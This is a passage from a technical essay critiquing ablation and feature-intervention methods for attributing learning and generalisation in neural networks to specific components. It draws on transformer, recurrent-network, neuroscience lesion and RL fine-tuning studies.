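More recent experiments intervene from the start of training, which is closer to the five-score design. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, built a tool that holds chosen activations at fixed values throughout training. They used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads in its second layer. The model saw two labelled images, then a third of the same kind as one of them, and had to give the matching label. The researchers assigned labels at random for each sequence, so the model could succeed only by using the labelled examples in that sequence.

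After ordinary training, all eight heads behaved to some degree like induction heads. Ablating the strongest, head 3, lowered accuracy from nearly 100% to about 98%. Ablating any other single head hardly affected it. The researchers then trained the model from scratch eight times with only one second-layer head active, a different one each time. Every run reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training task. Since each head was missing from seven successful runs, no single head was necessary for learning the task.

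The full model learned faster, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the extra heads speed up training but aren't strictly necessary. A head's strength in the full model also didn't predict how quickly it learned alone. Head 1, for example, was the second strongest in the full model but the third slowest to learn on its own.

Ablation, limited retraining and training from scratch can give different impressions of a component's role. For example, in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) added a module to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in a hidden state. The module, loosely modelled on the cerebellum, adjusts the hidden state at each step. In one task, the network had to report whether the last bit of a sequence matched the bit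 $N-1$ steps earlier. In the other, it had to report whether the last $N$ bits contained an odd number of ones. $N$ rose by one whenever the network exceeded 98% accuracy.

Silencing the module after training lowered accuracy by an average of 37 points on the matching task and 45 on the odd-or-even task, where accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then kept the module silent and retrained only the readout, the final set of weights that converts the hidden state into an answer. They do not say how long they retrained it. Accuracy recovered partly on the matching task at larger values of $N$ and very little on the odd-or-even task.

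This result rules out one explanation of the drop, that the hidden state still held the answer in a form the old readout couldn't use. It is weak evidence that the network could not relearn the task, because the recurrent weights stayed frozen. With the module silent, a separate linear classifier did little better than chance at extracting the answer to the matching task from the hidden state. The readout is also linear, so retraining it could not have recovered much performance on that task.

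Voce and colleagues also trained networks that never had the module, for up to 1,000 epochs. The table gives averages over three runs. The halfway point is half of the highest $N$ that any of their models reached on the task.

| Network | Highest $N$, matching | Highest $N$, odd or even | Epochs to halfway, matching | Epochs to halfway, odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the module | 34.7 | 19.0 | 217 | 146 |
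| Without the module | 31.0 | 16.3 | 443 | 300 |

The trained network depended heavily on the module, but networks without it reached 86% to 89% of the same difficulty at about half the speed. These networks had a larger recurrent core to keep the total number of weights about equal, so some of their success may come from that extra capacity. The result also depends on the rest of the network. With a more sophisticated recurrent core, the version without the module reached a slightly higher $N$ on the matching task than the version with it (33.7 versus 32.3).

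Another approach leaves every component in place but removes the training signal that builds the one being studied. Language models develop induction heads suddenly, at about the time they become better at learning from examples in the prompt, and some researchers had suggested that many in-context learning abilities depended on this stage. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training billion-parameter models without any training signal from tokens that could be predicted by copying an earlier sequence. These tokens made up 31.7% of the text.

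The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads, and they repeated random sequences with 66% lower accuracy than a normally trained model. But they were about as good at tasks that require more than copying, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing two other countries with their capitals. Their average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% after normal training. When the answer never appeared among the examples, the new models did better, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%.

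As a control, Şahin and colleagues also trained a model without the signal from the same number of randomly chosen tokens. At step 5,000, this model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the model trained without the signal for copying. The drop was therefore due to which tokens lost the signal, not how many. The experiment is evidence against induction heads greatly helping the model learn these other tasks, but it can't exclude a smaller role, because the heads were weakened rather than removed.

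None of these experiments uses RL. Nobody seems to have published an RL fine-tuning run that keeps a component ablated throughout, although a thorough literature search might find one. *Thinking Sparks!* ablates heads only after training, and treats a resulting drop in performance as strong causal evidence that the heads are a critical part of the newly acquired reasoning circuits. Even if the drop is large and specific, this ablation gives only the fourth of the five scores, and does not show whether GRPO could have achieved the same gain without those heads.

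### Temporary and permanent lesions

The drop from 60 to 45 in the invented example may also exaggerate how much the trained model relied on the component. Neuroscientists can investigate this kind of error by comparing the effects of temporarily silencing a brain area with those of permanently destroying it. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) makes this comparison in rats and songbirds.

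The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting a drug that silenced part of the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill in all five rats tested. Yet rats performed normally 5 to 10 days after the same laboratory had destroyed their motor cortex, without any practice in between. One rat that underwent both procedures performed badly under the drug, but its skill was intact ten days after the permanent lesion.

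When researchers silenced Nif, a zebra finch brain area that sends signals to the song-producing area HVC, adult birds' songs degraded into something like the babbling of young birds. After researchers permanently destroyed Nif, however, songs were close to normal when the birds began to sing again two days later. Recovery in HVC may explain this. In four birds with damage on one side of the brain, HVC's activity between songs dropped sharply after the lesion and then recovered over several hours, and the birds sang normally by the second day.

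Otchy and colleagues conclude that HVC could produce the song without information from Nif, but not immediately after losing its usual input. Their simulations suggest that HVC neurons compensated for the loss by adjusting their own sensitivity. The researchers call an area's role permissive if the behaviour requires its activity but no information from it, and instructive if it supplies information that the rest of the system lacks. Nif's role was permissive, but silencing it made that role look instructive.

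Ablating a component in a finished language model resembles temporarily silencing part of a brain, because later components receive unfamiliar input. They may compensate within the same run, but their weights don't adjust. Unlike a brain, the model won't recalibrate over time, and retraining it on the task would let it relearn the task as well as recalibrate. A possible solution is to train the ablated RL model briefly on text unrelated to the task. If its score then rose from 45 to nearly 60, the ablation probably caused most of the original drop by disrupting later components. An intact copy would need the same training, to check whether the training itself changed the score.

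This check matters because the five scores can't always distinguish a replaceable route from general damage. Suppose RL makes the model write much longer solutions, in which a single error is more likely to ruin the answer. If ablating a component causes occasional errors, it could then lower the base model's score by 2 points and the RL-trained model's by 15, while a model trained without the component learns to avoid those errors and scores 58. A replaceable route would produce the same scores, but here the component did nothing to produce the gain.

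Permanent lesions can mislead in the opposite direction. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that recovery after a lesion can mean either that the area was never directly involved or that another area compensated for its loss. *Methods matter* describes a case of compensation involving two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one area have only a temporary deficit, while those that lose both have a lasting one.

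The score of 58 in the example therefore shows only that the model can learn to reach that score without the component. The ordinary RL model may still have relied on it. To find what the model used instead, a researcher could identify the components that the retrained model relies on, then train again with those removed as well. If the score then stayed near 38, the original component and the others would be substitutes for each other, provided that the model could still learn with all of them removed.

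The rats also provide a real example of a component that aids learning. According to Otchy and colleagues, rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever skill but can later perform it without that area. Ablating only finished models would not reveal a component with this role.

### Training budget and exploration

If training without a component produces little gain, the run may have been too short. After 300 epochs, the recurrent networks with the module were well past the halfway point on the matching task, while those without it had not reached that point. Stopping then would have made the module look much more necessary than it did after 1,000 epochs. In the small transformer, stopping just after the full model had learned the task would have made some of the single-head runs look like failures.

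Training the ablated model for longer creates the opposite problem if the intact model doesn't get the same extra training, as DistilGPT2 illustrates. The safest approach is to train both models until their scores level off and to report their full learning curves. If the component only affects the speed of learning, removing it will then show up as a delay. Several runs of each model are also necessary because RL results vary by chance.

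In RL, unlike in supervised training, an ablation can prevent learning by changing which answers the model samples. If the ablated model rarely solves hard questions, few groups of answers will have the mix of right and wrong that GRPO needs. Other components might be able to support the gain but hardly ever receive an update that would produce it.

Researchers can't always tell from the ablated base model's score whether GRPO can improve it. Suppose the intact base model has a 40% chance of solving each question. If it samples four answers per question, it produces both correct and incorrect answers 84% of the time. Suppose the ablated model always solves the same 38% of questions and never solves the others. Its score is only 2 points lower, but each group of answers is all correct or all incorrect, so GRPO can't improve it. The five scores would then be compatible with the component being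 a sole route or an aid to learning, depending on how the RL-trained model responded to ablation. Researchers should therefore report how often each model produces mixed groups at the start of training and throughout.

One way to test for lost exploration is to train the ablated model by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the intact model wrote during its own RL run. If the ablated model then reaches about 58, the component was probably needed to find good answers, and other components can produce them once training supplies examples. If it stays near 38, lost exploration is a less likely explanation. An intact base model should be trained on the same examples for comparison, because even it might not reach the full RL gain through supervised fine-tuning.

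## From performance to generalisation

The argument's fourth premise is that the results of both interventions hold on new tasks as well as on the kind of task used in training. Ablating the component can test whether performance on new tasks depends on it, but a fall in performance does not show that the component drives generalisation, because every task may need it. Removing the universal head that Bair and colleagues found, for example, would probably lower the score on almost any new task.

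A component can also be necessary for generalisation without generalising itself. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. Answering yes whenever the sentences share most of their words works well on this dataset. They then tested the model on HANS, which contains pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

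Bhaskar and colleagues used mean ablation to search twelve times, with different random seeds, for smaller subnetworks that behaved like the full model on MNLI. With half the components removed, every subnetwork's MNLI accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the full model's, but accuracy on one kind of HANS pair ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Removing different heads can therefore affect accuracy similarly on familiar data but very differently on new data.

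Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including smaller ones that barely generalised. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences, the information the shortcut uses. Yet removing all nine heads from the full model sharply lowered its accuracy on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that the model learns these heads early and later adds others, which use their output to compute something more sophisticated. The nine heads support only the shortcut by themselves, but a researcher who saw only the ablation result might credit them with generalisation.

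### Transfer beyond what training-type performance predicts

A stronger claim is that removing the component lowers performance on new tasks more than the drop on training-type tasks would predict. Research on image classifiers offers a way to make this precise. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers on standard test images and on images that differed from these. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard images and 75% on the new ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model does slightly better on the new images, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

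To separate accuracy from robustness, they define

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are model $f$'s accuracies on the standard and new images, and $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on new images that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. They estimated $\beta$ from 78 ordinary models. In many cases, a technique that seemed to make a model more robust had only made it more accurate on the standard images, and the trend predicted the rest.

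The same approach works for components. Let $P_t$ be performance on training-type tasks, $P_n$ performance on new tasks, $M$ the intact model and $M_A$ the model with component $A$ ablated. The component's effect on transfer is

$$T(A) = \big[P_n(M_A) - P_n(M)\big] - \big[\beta(P_t(M_A)) - \beta(P_t(M))\big]$$

The first bracket is the observed change on new tasks, and the second is the change predicted from the training-type score. If $T(A)$ is negative, removing $A$ harms new tasks more than predicted.

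In this case, $\beta$ should come from other ablations of the same model, because damaged models may not follow the same trend as separately trained ones. A researcher could remove increasing numbers of matched random components and fit a curve to the results.

| Model | Training-type tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95 | 60 |
| A few random components ablated | 90 | 52 |
| More random components ablated | 85 | 46 |
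| A ablated | 85 | 45 |
| B ablated | 90 | 40 |

Removing A lowers performance on new tasks by 15 points. Random ablations that do the same damage to training-type tasks lower it by 14, so $T(A)$ is only −1 and A probably serves both kinds of task. Removing B lowers performance on new tasks by 20 points, compared with the 8 predicted from its effect on training-type tasks, so $T(B)$ is −12 and B, unlike A, has a substantial effect on transfer.

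The formula also applies to fine-tuning if $M_A$ is the trained model with the component's update undone. Here too, strong results on training-type tasks don't guarantee an effect on transfer. In the restricted RL experiments with the larger Qwen model, the half of the heads that learned familiar instructions best had no clear advantage on unfamiliar ones.

### Ceilings and scales

Without random ablations, A's effects on training-type tasks and new tasks are hard to compare, because the intact model is close to the ceiling on training-type tasks, where losing a few points can represent a lot of damage. Removing A lowers accuracy by 10 points on training-type tasks and 15 on new tasks, which suggests that A matters more for new tasks. However, the error rate triples on training-type tasks, from 5% to 15%, and rises by less than half on new tasks, from 40% to 55%.

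Measuring both effects in log-odds reverses the answer. The log-odds of a score $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They fall by 1.21 on training-type tasks but by only 0.61 on new tasks, so on this scale A matters about twice as much for training-type tasks as for new ones. If the log-odds on new tasks had also fallen by 1.21, the score there would have been 31%, not 45%.

Neither scale is always right. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) recommends the probit scale, which resembles log-odds, because it often makes the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the image dataset CIFAR-10, a line on this scale explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. But *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) finds that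 two straight segments on the ordinary scale could fit almost as well as a probit line, and suggests that the good probit fit may be a coincidence.

Performance on familiar data may not reliably predict performance on new data. In one test by Miller and colleagues, classifiers had to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that wasn't in their training data. Classifiers with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. If the scores of ablated language models varied this much, a single low score on a new task would be weak evidence about the component.

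Comparing ablations that leave the model with the same training-type score avoids much of the problem. Removing either A or the larger random set leaves the model at 85% on training-type tasks. On new tasks, the model scores 45% without A and 46% without the random set. Any scale that preserves order keeps the first score lower and can change only the size of the gap. The researcher could also use harder training-type problems, which the intact model solves 60% of the time, so that both tests start from the same score.

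Dividing one gain by another can also reverse a ranking. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths by RL and by supervised fine-tuning. Their transferability index is the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain on maths, multiplied by 100. They trained one supervised model on solutions that a larger model wrote in its reasoning mode, and another on solutions written without that mode.

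| Model | Maths average | Non-reasoning average | Non-reasoning index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 45.7 | n/a |
| Supervised, reasoning mode | 49.8 | 21.1 | −41.2 |
| Supervised, no reasoning mode | 32.3 | 29.0 | −250.2 |
| RL | 53.8 | 53.2 | +29.3 |

The model trained without the reasoning mode lost less on non-reasoning tasks than the other supervised model, but its index was about six times as bad because its maths gain was smaller. On other reasoning tasks, its index was +741.5, compared with +79.6 for the RL model, although the RL model scored higher on three of the four benchmarks. Most of the +741.5 comes from one planning benchmark, where the model trained without the reasoning mode improved from 10.7% to 69.3%. It scored lower than the base model on two of the other three.

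### Single units and generalisation

Researchers used ablation to study generalisation before large language models. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared networks that had learned real patterns with networks that had memorised random labels. They removed progressively more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training data, because a network that has memorised random labels can't do well on new data. The memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer units were removed.

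They then trained 200 networks with the same structure on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, varying the starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In a further experiment with 96 combinations of training settings, the correlation between robustness to ablation and test accuracy was 0.914.

This evidence concerns whole networks and does not identify a unit that drives generalisation. If anything, it suggests that ablating a single unit should have less effect in networks that generalise well. The correlation may also have a common cause, since settings such as the learning rate can affect both robustness and test accuracy. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and Morcos and colleagues left performance on a different distribution to future research.

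They also found that units responding selectively to one class of image were no more important than other units, and suggested that such units might even be harmful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides what these units do. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Meyes and colleagues later found some units that mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some that didn't seem to matter at all.

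Choosing the worst-affected of 365 classes after the ablation exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some classes will look worse by chance. This selection probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the damaged classes matched what the units responded to. For example, removing a unit sensitive to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

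Results on new tasks, like results on classes, need to be examined separately, because an average could hide components that matter for only one kind of generalisation. In the BERT experiment, one subnetwork scored 41.4% on HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects but 18.0% on pairs involving "if", while another scored 19.5% on the swapped pairs and 50.2% on the "if" pairs.

### A feature study of generalisation after RL

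In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues make the most direct claim to have found components that control generalisation. (They are a different group from the Shi and colleagues who trained half of a model's attention heads.) They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the 47,000 maths problems that Huan and colleagues had assembled. They trained one version with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and the other with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model. The general average in the table covers five multiple-choice benchmarks in science, medicine and common sense.

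| Model | MATH-500 | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 38.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| After RL | 77.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 53.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 69.2 | 40.8 |
| After RL | 71.4 | 55.6 |

The RL and supervised versions of Qwen2.5-7B are almost equally good at maths, but the RL version scores nearly 15 points higher on the general benchmarks. This is close to the comparison described above, between models with equal scores on the type of task they were trained on, and it suggests that the type of training affected transfer. However, the RL version beats the base model by only 1.9 points, so most of the gap comes from the supervised version getting worse. The supervised runs also used a learning rate fifty times higher, which may have contributed to that decline.

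CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, accounts for more than 60% of the smaller model's general gain from RL. The smaller base model scored 20.1% on the benchmark's five-option questions, about what guessing would give, while the larger base model scored 77.6%. The smaller model may have been unable to handle the question format, in which case RL could have raised its score without improving its common sense.

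To compare the models internally, Shi, Han and colleagues trained a sparse crosscoder. This is a small network that describes several models' activations using one shared dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any token. The version for three models computes the features and then reconstructs each model's activations as

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}\, a^{(i)}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{(i)}(x) = W^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}$$

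where $a^{(i)}(x)$ is model $i$'s residual-stream activation at the middle layer, $f(x)$ is the list of feature activations, and $i$ covers the base, supervised and RL models. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. If one model's vector is much larger than the others, the feature belongs mainly to that model. Supervised fine-tuning produced many such features and RL produced few. The researchers conclude that RL mostly preserves and reweights features that the models share.

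They then looked for features responsible for generalisation:

1. For each of the five general benchmarks, they found the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model answered incorrectly. They call these "generalization-critical samples".
2. At the last token of each question, they measured how much more active each feature was in the RL model than in the base model, and averaged the difference over the questions.
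3. They kept the features whose average difference was more than 20% of the largest on that benchmark.
4. They kept only the features that passed on all five benchmarks.

This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. The last step makes it more likely that the features serve every task, which is the alternative that must be ruled out to show generalisation. Because the procedure includes no maths problems and no questions that both models answered correctly, a feature that RL strengthened on all text could pass every step.

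Step 2 can also find a difference where there is none. The crosscoder learned to add the models' contributions together, but the researchers encoded each model separately. Suppose two models have identical activations, and the crosscoder takes 80% of a feature's value from the RL model and 20% from the base model. Its training objective doesn't require an equal split, and it reconstructs both models well because the sum is still correct. But when each model is encoded separately, the feature appears four times as active in the RL model.

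The researchers tested the features by setting them to zero in the RL model and to 3.0 in the base model. They again used only questions that the RL model had answered correctly and the base model had missed. They included two benchmarks that they hadn't used to select the features, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and PIQA (everyday physics). The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Options per question | Zeroing, 4B | Zeroing, 7B | Amplifying, 4B | Amplifying, 7B |
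|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | 4 or 5 | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | 4 | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4, with rare exceptions | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (not used in selection) | 4 | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA (not used in selection) | 2 | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

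The researchers conclude that these features are necessary for successful generalisation and causally responsible for it. But with the features set to zero, the RL model still gave between 54% and 88% of its correct answers. The features were therefore necessary for at most a minority of the correct answers on each benchmark.

### Selection on the outcome

The researchers selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model answered incorrectly, so the models start at 100% and 0%. Zeroing can only lower the RL model's score, and amplification can only raise the base model's. Any intervention that changes some answers will therefore seem to support the claim, even if it does at least as much harm as good on the full benchmark.

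For example, the larger base model scored 86.9% on SciQ, so it missed 13.1% of the questions. Even if amplification corrected 55.6% of all those misses, accuracy would rise by only 7.3 points. If amplification also made the model miss one in ten of the questions it had answered correctly, it would lose 8.7 points, and overall accuracy would fall.

Such a reversal has a precedent. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to review and revise its answers to CommonsenseQA. When they used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, so the revisions corrected 57% of the mistakes. When they let the model revise any answer, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. An intervention that can correct more than half of a model's mistakes can therefore still sharply lower its accuracy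 by making correct answers wrong.

Choosing questions that one model got wrong also distorts comparisons with other models. ImageNet-A consists of images that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on standard images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, ImageNet-A scores rose steeply with standard accuracy. The trend bends at ResNet-50 because the images were chosen from its mistakes.

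Selected questions can suggest generalisation even where there was no overall gain. RL lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA from 77.6% to 76.1%, so fewer answers must have changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Yet the study treats the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right as clear instances of generalisation, and uses them to select and test features. Such questions can be found for any two models that make somewhat different mistakes.

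LogiQA and PIQA, which the researchers didn't use to select the features, address the narrower question of whether those features affect other tasks. But the researchers still chose questions from both benchmarks according to which model had answered them correctly, so these scores could also move in only one direction.

### What guessing would correct

Random guessing would correct some of the base model's mistakes, since it would be right about 25% of the time on questions with four options, 20% with five and 50% with two. Seven of the fourteen amplification gains exceed the guessing rate. The largest, 55.6 points on SciQ, is more than twice that rate, but the gain of 12.5 points on OpenBookQA is only half of it. None of the four gains on LogiQA and PIQA exceeds the guessing rate.

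A better comparison than guessing is a random switch to a different option, because a guess can repeat the original wrong answer. Such switches would correct 33% of mistakes with four options and 25% with five, and only five of the gains exceed these rates. PIQA has two options, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it. The gains on PIQA therefore show only that amplification changed 28.2% and 32.9% of the wrong answers, not that it favoured the right ones.

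A disturbance that carries no information about the question could also produce a gain above these rates. RL moved the model from the wrong option to the right one on every selected question, so the right answer may often have been the base model's close second choice. If so, almost any disturbance might correct many answers. For the same reason, the RL model's correct answers to these questions may be unusually easy to disrupt, which would exaggerate the effect of setting features to zero.

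A matched random control would help here. The researchers could set 50 random features with similar typical activations and output sizes to zero or to 3.0, then count how many answers change in each direction. The paper doesn't report such a control or the number of questions behind each percentage. The smallest set that could produce both of the larger model's OpenBookQA figures has 32 questions. If the set were that small, amplification would have corrected four of them, while guessing would correct eight on average.

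### The evidence the generalisation claim still needs

Shi, Han and colleagues provide good evidence that RL and supervised fine-tuning on the same maths problems can affect other tasks very differently. They also show that changing a fairly small set of features alters answers on seven benchmarks, two of which they didn't use to choose the features. Some of the gains from amplifying the features, particularly on SciQ and ARC-Challenge, are large enough to suggest that the features do more than disturb the model at random. These results support the claim that the features affect the output on new tasks, and that some correct answers depend on them.

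The study can't show that the features affect transfer beyond what maths performance predicts, because it reports no intervention on maths problems. If zeroing the features also caused a large drop on MATH-500, they might support general abilities such as reading the question or committing to an answer. The strongest available test would use every question in each benchmark, including the maths ones, and weaken the features gradually as well as removing them. The researchers could then check whether this lowers scores on the other tasks more than intervening on random features that reduce maths scores by the same amount.

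Another test could use the supervised version of Qwen2.5-7B, which nearly matches the RL version on maths but does much worse on the general benchmarks. If the 16 features explain that difference, setting them to their RL-model values in the supervised model should raise its general scores and leave its maths score roughly unchanged. Doing the same with random features should have a smaller effect.
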